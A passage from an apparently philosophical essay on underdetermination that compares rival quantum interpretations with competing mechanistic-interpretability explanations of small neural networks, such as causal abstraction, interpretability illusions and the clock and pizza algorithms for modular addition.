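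Barrett concludes that the answer depends on what people mean by "equivalent" and by the names of the theories. His proof covers only models where one can always recover the velocity from the momentum, though Bradley (2025) argues that it extends, in a precise sense, to gauge theories. None of this refutes North outright, since she can insist that forces or energies are among the things that matter. But anyone who infers the structure of the world directly from the mathematics has to explain why the sign in general relativity is an exception. North may be willing to reject some commonly accepted equivalences. According to a review of her later book, *Physics, Structure, and Reality*, she doubts even that the Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures of quantum mechanics, a stock example of equivalence, describe the same world.

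### Bohmian mechanics and many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave function, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. Suppose the wave function splits into two equal parts, one heading for a detector on the left and the other for a detector on the right. If the Schrödinger equation also applies to the detectors, they end up in a combination of "left clicked" and "right clicked". Yet in each run people find that only one has clicked. Textbooks therefore add that a measurement makes the wave function collapse to one outcome. By the Born rule, the probability of finding the electron in a place is the squared size of the wave function there, so each detector clicks half the time. But textbooks don't define "measurement", and the resulting difficulty is called the measurement problem.

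In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, the electron always has a definite position. Both parts of the wave exist, but the electron travels in only one of them, at a velocity that the wave determines through a "guiding equation". The electron's starting position determines which detector clicks. If the starting positions follow the Born rule, later positions do too, so the left detector clicks in half the runs. The theory needs probabilities only because nobody knows exactly where the electron started.

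In Hugh Everett's 1957 proposal, now called the many-worlds interpretation, both detectors click, but in separate branches of the wave function, and a copy of the experimenter in each branch sees one click. The proposal adds neither definite positions nor collapse. The branches of anything as large as a detector soon stop interfering noticeably with one another.

These two theories describe very different worlds, but most physicists believe they predict the same results. There are general proofs that Bohmian mechanics gives the same statistics as standard quantum mechanics, assuming that particles start out distributed by the Born rule, a condition called quantum equilibrium. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that this condition might have failed in the early universe and left detectable traces.

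The many-worlds interpretation has a problem with probability. Suppose the wave function splits so that the Born rule gives the left detector 90% and the right 10%. Both detectors click, each in its own branch, so supporters have to explain why the experimenter should expect the left one. Several have offered derivations of the rule, which critics reject. If the critics are right, the theory doesn't yet predict anything about frequencies, so the claim of empirical equivalence fails.

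### A disputed measurement of speed

A recent optics experiment tested whether Bohmian mechanics can be challenged experimentally even though it is held to predict the same results as standard quantum mechanics. Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, defend their group's claim to have measured the speed of particles in a region they could not enter under classical mechanics. The group sent light along a channel towards a step that reflects it, with a faint tail reaching past the step. Beyond the step, a second channel runs alongside the first, and light crosses between them at a known rate. Slower particles have more time to cross, so the share of light in the second channel indicates their speed. Over a short distance x, this share is about (Jx/v)², where J is the strength of the coupling between the channels and v is the speed. The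 group found speeds of thousands of kilometres per second, whereas the standard guiding equation of Bohmian mechanics implies that the particles there are almost stationary.

Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025) replied with *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, whose full abstract is "No, it does not." They point out that the experimenters calculated the speed from the share of light in each channel, and Bohmian mechanics predicts the same shares as standard quantum mechanics. In their view, the formula no longer measures motion beyond the step, but how quickly two wave patterns fade. They also estimate that light leaking through the mirrors gives the particles a true Bohmian velocity of about 30 kilometres per second, which agrees with the experimenters' separate measurement using interference.

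Klaers and colleagues accept that Bohmian mechanics reproduces the observed light, but they challenge its guiding equation, which doesn't follow from the Schrödinger equation. They construct an alternative in which particles move in both directions beyond the step, at speeds compatible with their measurement, and the distribution of light is exactly the same.

Both sides predict the same detector readings, so the readings cannot rule out the standard guiding equation. They disagree about whether a procedure that measures speed before the step still measures it afterwards, and their answers depend partly on the theory they hold. Bohmian mechanics also has empirically equivalent rivals of its own. Klaers and colleagues note that an unlimited number of guiding laws would fit the same distribution.

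### Collapse theories and their experimental limits

Spontaneous-collapse theories also solve the measurement problem, but by changing the Schrödinger equation. In the best-known version, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) published in 1986, each particle's wave function collapses to a small region at random moments, whether or not anyone measures it. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) gives the average rate as about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or once in 300 million years. A detector with 10²³ particles would undergo ten million collapses every second, and one is usually enough to leave it in a definite state, either clicked or not clicked.

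In a later version called continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), the collapse is gradual. It depends on a rate, λ, and a distance, r_C, which GRW took to be about 10⁻⁷ metres. Collapse gives particles tiny random kicks, which make charged particles give off radiation. Physicists can therefore test for collapse by looking for these effects, without putting anything large into two places at once.

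*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a search for this radiation with a large underground xenon detector. The search limited λ/r_C² to less than 3.0 × 10⁻³ per second per square metre, with 90% confidence. GRW's values give 10⁻¹⁶/10⁻¹⁴, or 10⁻², which is about three times the limit. This was the first experiment to exclude those values for the simplest kind of CSL.

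A supporter could respond by lowering λ to a quarter of GRW's value, and a detector would still collapse within a millionth of a second. The limit also assumes that the noise that causes the kicks is equally strong at all frequencies. If it is weaker at X-ray frequencies, there may be too little radiation to see.

Other experiments depend less on that assumption. *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (2026) describes an experiment that sends atoms along two paths at once and checks that they still interfere. At small r_C, the experiment limits λ/r_C² only to 4.4 × 10⁶, over a billion times weaker than the xenon result, but it tests more directly whether superpositions survive. *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025) collects further limits from cold atoms, gravitational-wave instruments, vibrating cantilevers and unexplained heat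 in very cold equipment. It also shows minimum collapse rates that theorists have proposed. Supporters cannot keep lowering λ indefinitely, because if collapse were too rare, the theory could no longer explain why a detector ends up in one state.

### Quine's case and the reply to it

Collapse theories make different predictions from standard quantum mechanics, and physicists only needed better instruments to test them. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that some rival theories would remain even after every possible observation, because a theory makes claims that go beyond anything observable. He also argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When a prediction fails, they can keep the hypothesis and change one of those assumptions.

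Quine later saw that some examples of rival theories with the same predictions were trivial. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book would appear to contradict the old one but would state the same theory. He concluded that the interesting rivals are those that no such rewording could reconcile. He thought they must exist, though he had no proof.

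In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that empirical equivalence is less permanent than Quine's argument requires. A theory's predictions depend on auxiliary theories about such things as instruments and background conditions, and scientists revise these. What counts as observable also changes, so two theories that are empirically equivalent today may not be later. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favour one of two equivalent theories indirectly, because a theory that follows from a broader one gains support from any evidence for the broader one. Many physicists use similar reasoning against Bohmian mechanics, whose usual versions need a universal "now" that Einstein's relativity does without.

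The reply works well where the equivalence depends on an auxiliary assumption, such as quantum equilibrium. But Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds both apply the Schrödinger equation to measuring instruments as well as to the systems they measure. A new instrument that obeyed the equation would not distinguish the two theories, and one that didn't would mean both were wrong. As long as quantum equilibrium holds and many-worlds can account for probability, it is hard to see how any empirical result alone could decide between them.

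### Four verdicts

One could conclude that the rivals are equivalent. This is plausible for the spring, because one can translate between the methods without losing anything about its motion. It is less plausible for the quantum theories, because translating Bohmian mechanics into many-worlds would lose the particles' positions, which the wave function doesn't determine. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that Bohmian mechanics is a many-worlds theory whose supporters don't acknowledge it, because it keeps the whole wave function, including the parts without particles. Bohmians disagree, because they deny that those empty parts contain any experimenters.

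If the rivals aren't equivalent, then at most one is true, and both quantum theories could be false. Classical mechanics is certainly false, so for the spring we can only ask what a classical world would be like. It seems odd that such a world would contain a fact about whether force or energy is basic that its inhabitants could never discover. A hidden fact is much easier to accept in the quantum case, because there either is or isn't a second experimenter who saw the other result. Some philosophers hope to decide between such theories by simplicity, but there is no agreed way to weigh the extra equation in Bohmian mechanics against the extra worlds in many-worlds.

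Hilary Putnam rejected the assumption that there must be one correct description. He imagined a world with three objects. A logician who counts any combination of objects as a further object will find seven: the three originals, three pairs and one trio. Putnam held that "three" and "seven" are both right, each relative to a conceptual scheme, and that it is a mistake to ask how many objects there really are. Nelson Goodman went further, and thought that "the earth moves" and "the sun moves" can each be true in its own system and that there is no single world that both describe.

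Putnam's conceptual relativity fits the spring fairly well, since force and energy look like two ways of dividing up the same motion. However, one can define his seven-object vocabulary in terms of the three-object one, so it is unclear how this view differs from calling the theories equivalent. Conceptual relativity is harder to apply to many-worlds. Putnam's two logicians agree about everything except what to count as an object, whereas the quantum theories differ on whether someone had a certain experience. It would be strange if that person existed only relative to a scheme. Morrison's objection to perspectivism about the nucleus also applies here.

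Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is a more cautious response. He holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. He reads theories' claims about unobservable things literally, so he doesn't treat empirically equivalent theories as the same theory. But he thinks scientists can do their work without deciding which of those claims are true. A constructive empiricist can therefore use whichever method is convenient for the spring, accept Bohmian mechanics without believing in its hidden trajectories, and treat the xenon result as a normal test of whether CSL is adequate.

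Critics object that the line between observable and unobservable things is vague and depends on accidents of human eyesight. The many-worlds interpretation adds another difficulty. Van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because people could see them by travelling there. Nobody here can travel to another branch, but if it exists, it contains ordinary tables and people who see them. It is unclear whether those tables are observable in his sense, and the answer affects whether many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are empirically equivalent. His view also doesn't help people who want to understand why an electron arrived on the left, unless understanding requires less than truth.

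### Understanding with a theory one can use

Henk de Regt thinks it does. In his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, provided the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible if its users have the skills to work with its particular features. One sign of this is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without calculating exactly.

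The spring shows how this can vary between equivalent methods. Someone used to thinking about forces can tell that a stiffer spring will make the mass swing faster. Someone who thinks about energy can see that the mass will be fastest in the middle, where all the stored energy has become motion. With Hamilton's method, a graph of momentum against position is a closed loop, and one can easily see that friction would turn it into an inward spiral. Barrett cites Richard Feynman's advice that a good theorist may benefit from having several viewpoints on one theory.

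People can also disagree about which version of a theory is intelligible. Barrett recounts that Erwin Schrödinger was "repelled" by Werner Heisenberg's matrix version of quantum mechanics because he could not visualise it, and that Heisenberg had an equally low opinion of Schrödinger's wave version. John von Neumann later showed that the two were equivalent in an important sense. If they are the same theory, one cannot be true and the other false, so a physicist's finding a theory intelligible is not evidence that it is true. De Regt can accept this because he holds that intelligibility is relative to the people using the theory.

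He also allows false theories to give understanding, as non-factivists about the ideal gas do. On his account, Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds can both give understanding to people who have learned to use them. Drezet and colleagues point out that physicists use Bohm-style trajectories successfully in optics, and supporters of many-worlds find it natural to think about quantum computers in terms of branches. A factivist can attribute much of this success to what the theories have in common. Both use the same wave function, so a physicist using either can learn how an interference pattern depends on the distance between two slits.

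This shared part doesn't explain why the left detector clicked and the right one didn't. A Bohmian answers that the electron started in a part of the wave that led to the left. A many-worlds theorist answers that the question rests on a mistake, because the right detector clicked too. At most one of these answers is correct. De Regt can say that both physicists understand the click by the standards of their own theory, but at least one of them is still wrong about what happened, like someone who blames an arsonist for an electrical fire. Unlike someone using the ideal gas model, neither physicist can stop asserting the disputed part of her theory and keep her answer.

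## Small logic networks: many explanations of one network

Anyone with a neural network's files can read and alter every number in it, whereas a physicist can't check whether an electron followed one of Bohm's trajectories. Even with this access, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many explanations of the same network met the usual standards. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics for the property these standards lacked, which is that only one explanation can meet the standard for a given behaviour.

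### Two formulas for XOR

Their networks learned logic gates, which take inputs that are true (1) or false (0) and return a value of the same kind. Exclusive or, known as XOR, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The two-switch network described earlier computes it. If L means that the left switch is on and R means that the right switch is on, XOR is

(L or R) and not (L and R)

but it is also

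(L and not R) or (R and not L)

| L, R | L or R | L and R | L and not R | R and not L | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two-switch network, neuron A adds the inputs, neuron B is 1 only when both switches are on, and the output is A − 2B. So B seems to represent "L and R", and A is above zero exactly when "L or R" is true. Neither neuron can represent "L and not R", because each has the same value when only L is on as when only R is on. The second formula is therefore wrong for this network, though it fits the alternative network described earlier, which has one neuron for "L and not R" and another for "R and not L".

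### Finding a circuit or testing an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues tested two ways researchers can explain a network's behaviour. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and search the network for neurons that carry out its steps.

A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. Without neuron B, the two-switch network gets one input in four wrong, so neuron A alone is a circuit with an error of 0.25.

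To interpret a circuit, researchers need a mapping that translates activations into the values of an algorithm's variables. They might read each neuron as false at zero and true above zero, and the output as true above 0.5. The mapping is consistent if applying the algorithm to the translated neuron values gives the same result as translating the network's output. With both switches on, A is 2 and B is 1. Both translate to true, so "A and not B" is false. The network outputs 0, which also translates to false.

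The gate "A differs from B" also passes the test, because the network's answer is true exactly when the translated values of A and B differ. This gate and "A and not B" give different outputs only when A is false and B is true. That never happens in normal use, because B means that both switches are on and A means that at least one is.

Researchers can create such a case with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which they make matching replacements in the network and the algorithm and compare the results. Suppose both switches are off, and a researcher gives B the value it has when both are on. A is still 0 and B is now 1, so the output is −2, which counts as false. "A and not B" is also false, but "A differs from B" is true.

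Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such replacements on which the network and the algorithm agree. Neuron B has 16 of them, one for each pair of a current input and an input to copy from. "A and not B" agrees with the network on all 16, giving an IIA of 1, and "A differs from B" agrees on 15.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They listed every circuit in it and found 85 with no error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The researchers also started with candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning that they have an IIA of 1 and are not just narrower versions of another such mapping. Each algorithm had some of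 these mappings.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once. The team had expected this, since such a network has less spare capacity. They found no further significant fall beyond four gates. Training on noisy inputs nearly halved the number of circuits but gave each about seven times as many interpretations. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the ambiguity doesn't come from training alone.

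The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. Each circuit still works when attached to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. But because the team chose to make the last layers so narrow, the result shows only that the problem can still occur in a network trained on real images. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the same question in pre-trained language models.

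Separately trained networks can also differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks (networks that process their inputs one step at a time) that all reached 100% accuracy on a task. By one criterion, the smallest group of units carrying the relevant variable had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences are less troubling than multiple explanations of one network, because each description can be correct about its own network.

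### Which explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues undercount explanations in some ways. In the experiments with networks of different sizes, they skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network, and when interpreting circuits they assumed that each gate occupies a single neuron. But they also count two explanations as incompatible whenever they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so some of the explanations they list don't seriously contradict each other.

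For a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. These use only six ways of translating the neurons' activations into true and false. Each of the six appears with four different choices of gates, which differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, the gates "A and not B" and "A differs from B" give different outputs only when A is false and B is true.

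Even the six interpretations are not all rivals. In three of them, a certain neuron is true unless both switches are on. In the other three, the same neuron is true only when both are off. Both descriptions are accurate because the neuron's activation reflects how many switches are on: it is high when none are, lower when one is and lowest when both are. The search could not return that answer because it allowed only two values for each neuron, so each interpretation is an abstraction that leaves out part of what the neuron does.

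The algorithms in this network overlap too. Four formulas passed the interchange test, with twelve placements among them. They form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only by swapping true and false. One pair uses the formula for "at least one switch but not both", and the other adds a redundant final check that at least one switch is on. If formulas that differ only by this swap count as the same, two algorithms and six placements are left.

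Some of these placements differ in whether the first or the third neuron in a layer carries "L or R". As with the faulty wiring and the lightning, these answers conflict only if each rules out the other neuron. The answers about the redundant check are harder to reconcile, because the network either performs the check or doesn't. So the tests don't single out one explanation, but they leave far fewer real rivals than the totals suggest. It is unclear how far the count of 910,000 would shrink.

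### Causal abstraction without limits

Interchange interventions are part of a theory called causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues presented the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected to how a network works. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables correspond to changes in the network that have matching effects.

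Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so swapping one neuron at a time would miss it. In an approach from Geiger's group, researchers instead rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and convert the result back. The rule for rewriting, called an alignment map, is usually a rotation, which turns the axes without bending them. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network matches the algorithm as often as possible.

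Allowing any reversible map makes this too easy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can then align perfectly with any network that performs the task, under four further conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must give different inputs different activations. Every layer must also have, for each possible output, some activations that would lead to it. Finally, the network must have enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the algorithm's steps.

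The proof applies when no two inputs produce the same activations. Someone with complete knowledge of the network could then build a map that identifies each input from its activations. The map could select whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map itself would be carrying out the algorithm. The proof doesn't apply to the two-switch network, because the left switch alone and the right switch alone produce the same activations in its neurons.

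Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one example of their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to supply the name Juana. Their algorithm first decides which of the two names is repeated and then gives the other. With a flexible map, it reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also aligned with small trained models that had failed to learn the task. But a map did badly when tested on names that had not appeared in its training.

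Philosophers had met a similar difficulty before neural networks became popular. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under loose definitions of running a program, nearly everything runs every program. Searle's example was that the wall behind him would count as running a word processor. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard discuss the result of Sutter's group as a new form of this argument. They accept that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the mapping between them is completely unconstrained.

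The obvious remedy is to restrict the map to rotations or other linear maps. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps succeeded only around the time the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map succeeded from the start of training. The researchers found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. But some networks seem to encode information nonlinearly, and an analyst who allows only linear maps may miss it.

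### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Even a linear change of coordinates can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention may make a network behave as if a variable had changed without using the pathway that normally carries that variable. Their example is a toy network with three hidden neurons that copies its input, x, to its output. The neurons take the values x, 0 and x. The output ignores the first neuron and adds twice the second to the third, so it equals x.

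Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. She patches along a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The first neuron's value would be 4 higher on input 5, and the patch adds half of that to each of the two neurons. The three values change from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for any pair of numbers, so the IIA is perfect. Yet the first neuron never affects the output, and the second is always zero in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch activates a dormant pathway.

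In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the "illusion" label. To detect illusions, Makelov's group removed any part of the chosen direction that doesn't affect the output, then checked whether the patch still worked. Wu's group applied this check to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Raising that neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the third neuron's direction overlaps with changes that don't affect the output. After removing the overlap, patching gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this criterion the correct explanation would also be an illusion.

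Wu and colleagues also doubt that Makelov's group found illusions in a real language model. When Makelov's group patched a single direction in one of GPT-2's layers, their IIA was at most 4.2%, although the model got the task right 91.6% of the time. Wu's group take the low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's group had relied instead on the change in the model's preference between the two names, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same.

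Part of the disagreement depends on what the explanation is for. Patching the mixed direction is enough for someone who only wants the output to be 5, but someone who wants to know how the network normally copies its input should point to the third neuron. They can confirm this by setting the other two neurons to zero and seeing that nothing changes. Méloux and colleagues think stating the goal resolves the dispute. It does for the toy example, but the objection that Wu's group raises to the detection method holds whatever the goal.

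Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that can arise without a dormant pathway. They consider a language model in which one direction separates masculine subjects from feminine ones and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two directions, so that replacing "man" with "woman" along the combined direction makes a plural verb more likely. An analyst could then report that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, which no competent model of English does. They found such maps in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a slight linear adjustment.

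They chose that example because it is absurd, but they found the same pattern for a hypothesis that researchers take seriously. Llama 3.1 8B might have a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64. If so, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They learned a map for which such interventions usually succeeded. But removing the two dimensions the map used reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as removing two random dimensions. They could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. The experiment doesn't show that Llama has no such variable, because other parts of the model may have made up for the loss, or the model may store the carry in a nonlinear form.

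### Choosing among explanations

One response is to accept any explanation that serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously, and it would suit a constructive empiricist. But explanations that work equally well on every case tried so far may fail differently on new ones, as the map for Juana and Kristi did with unfamiliar names. For example, "A differs from B" would be a useful account of the two-switch network until someone altered a neuron.

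*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and others, defends a stricter version of this response. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis made a dead salmon's brain appear to respond to social scenes. The paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, and check whether the same method finds an equally good explanation in a network with random weights. The most flexible maps would fail this check on the name task, because they worked perfectly on random models.

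Preferring the simplest explanation is less promising. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an alternative. The simplest explanation may also be wrong. The formula for XOR is shorter without the redundant check, but that is no evidence that the network skips the check. Restricting the complexity of the map is better justified, because it limits how much of the algorithm's computation the map can perform. However, the gender example shows that even a linear map can mislead.

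Stricter causal tests seem the best of the three where they are feasible. If two explanations of a network disagree about the effect of any activation, researchers can test them by experiment, whereas Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds may agree on every possible measurement. Researchers can force combinations of activations that never occur naturally, ablate the parts that an explanation uses, and require a causal reason for leaving out the rest. The gate "A differs from B" fails the first of these tests, and the map for carrying the one looks doubtful on the second. An analyst still has to decide whether behaviour in unnatural states matters, and a large network has too many combinations to try them all.

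More tests will not always reduce the explanations to one, nor should they. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes cases where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations from cases of overdetermination, in which a network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behaviour. If two neurons carry the same value and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, so an analyst who ablates them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. She has to ablate both to find out that the network needs at least one of them.

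## Arithmetic networks: how competing explanations were reconciled

A computer search produced the competing explanations of the small logic networks. For networks trained on arithmetic, competing explanations came from research groups that had each studied the weights closely. Later groups have partly resolved two of these disagreements, one about modular addition and one about combining permutations.

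### Adding angles

Modular addition works like a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12, and 12 itself is written as 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right, and much later it rather suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too, a pattern known as grokking.

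In their explanation, which later authors call the clock algorithm, the network first places each number at an angle on a circle. It then adds the two angles using formulas from trigonometry. Finally, it scores each possible answer, with the highest score going to the answer whose angle matches the total.

Modulo 12, each number is worth 30°, so 2 sits at 60° and 4 at 120°. Their coordinates are (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). With A and B for the two angles, the formulas give

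cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.25 − 0.75 = −1

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, the position of 6. A candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so 6 scores 1, 5 and 7 each score 0.87, and 0 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses several circles, known as frequencies, on which the numbers come in different orders. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. A wrong answer close to it on one circle is usually far from it on another, so adding the scores widens the right answer's lead.

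Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric formulas in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that adds numbers shown as pictures.

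### Averaging points

To add angles this way, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed to give the two numbers equal weight. It learned a different method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

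This network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. For 2 and 4 modulo 12, the average is (0, 0.87), directly above the centre. The averages of all other pairs that sum to 6 lie on the same vertical line, and every other answer has its own line. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the average is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

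An average can fall on either side of the centre. For example, 7 + 11 is also 6 modulo 12, and the average of those two points is (0, −0.5). The network must therefore treat opposite points alike, which it can do by taking an absolute value. Two ordinary neurons can compute this together if one passes on positive totals and the other passes on negative totals with the sign reversed.

The average gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart. Its distance from the centre is |cos((A − B)/2)|. For 2 and 4, this is cos 30°, or 0.87. This distance multiplies all the scores, so the right answer's lead over the other answers shrinks as the distance shrinks.

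| Numbers | Angle between them | Clock score for 6 | Pizza score for 6 | Pizza lead over 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 and 4 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0 and 6 | 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages of 0 and 6, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all exactly at the centre, where all the lines cross, but the answers are 6, 8, 10 and 0. A pizza network with only this circle could not distinguish these pairs.

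No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close. The network that Zhong and colleagues studied used three main circles, and one can calculate from their frequencies that the pairs closest to opposite differ by 26 on the first circle, 10 on the second and 2 on the third. When two numbers differ by 26, the average of their positions has a length of 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 on the others. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers left it with one circle and 91.4% when they left it with three.

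### Telling a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. In one, they nudged each number's point slightly and compared the effects on a score. Nudging either point has the same effect in the pizza algorithm, because only the average matters, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. On a measure where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention reached 99% and one with ordinary attention reached 33%.

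The other test checks whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, as in the pizza column of the table. The score depended strongly on that distance in the network with fixed attention and much less in the other. Zhong's group also isolated each circle in the fixed-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a fairly good fit.

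The two accounts mostly describe different networks. They compete only when both are proposed for the same network, and testing can then usually establish which is correct. The results are evidence against the idea that all networks learn modular addition in the same way. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circles.

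### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a problem about a large modulus with several about smaller ones.

Since 12 is 3 × 4, one can add 2 and 4 modulo 12 using remainders on division by 3 and by 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so it must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 6 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers that share a remainder.

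This doesn't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken's group therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on one of the network's circles. On the first circle in Zhong's network, each number is 17/59 of a turn further round than the one before. This puts 7 next to 0, because 7 × 17 is 119, or two full turns of 59 plus 1. One approximate coset around 0 is 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14.

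McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron whose response follows a simple wave around a circle fires only on an approximate coset. No single neuron identifies the answer, but the network can do so by combining neurons from several circles, each with its own frequency. The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. By the paper's formula, five random frequencies modulo 59 give a 90% chance that the right answer leads all others by at least 0.5, and 13 frequencies modulo a million give the same chance of a lead of at least 1.3.

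The researchers checked this on networks with one to four layers, including transformers with fixed and with learned attention. In most cases, replacing the first-layer neurons with the best-fitting waves did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies also grew roughly as predicted. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

### Whether the earlier accounts were wrong

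McCracken's group describe their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations. They compare it to a standard method of searching a set of connected points, which programmers can write with different ways of storing the points still to visit. On this reading, the new account describes clocks and pizzas more abstractly without refuting either. It leaves out how a network combines the two input points, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Nanda and colleagues had already explained one part of the account, that the network adds up scores from several frequencies.

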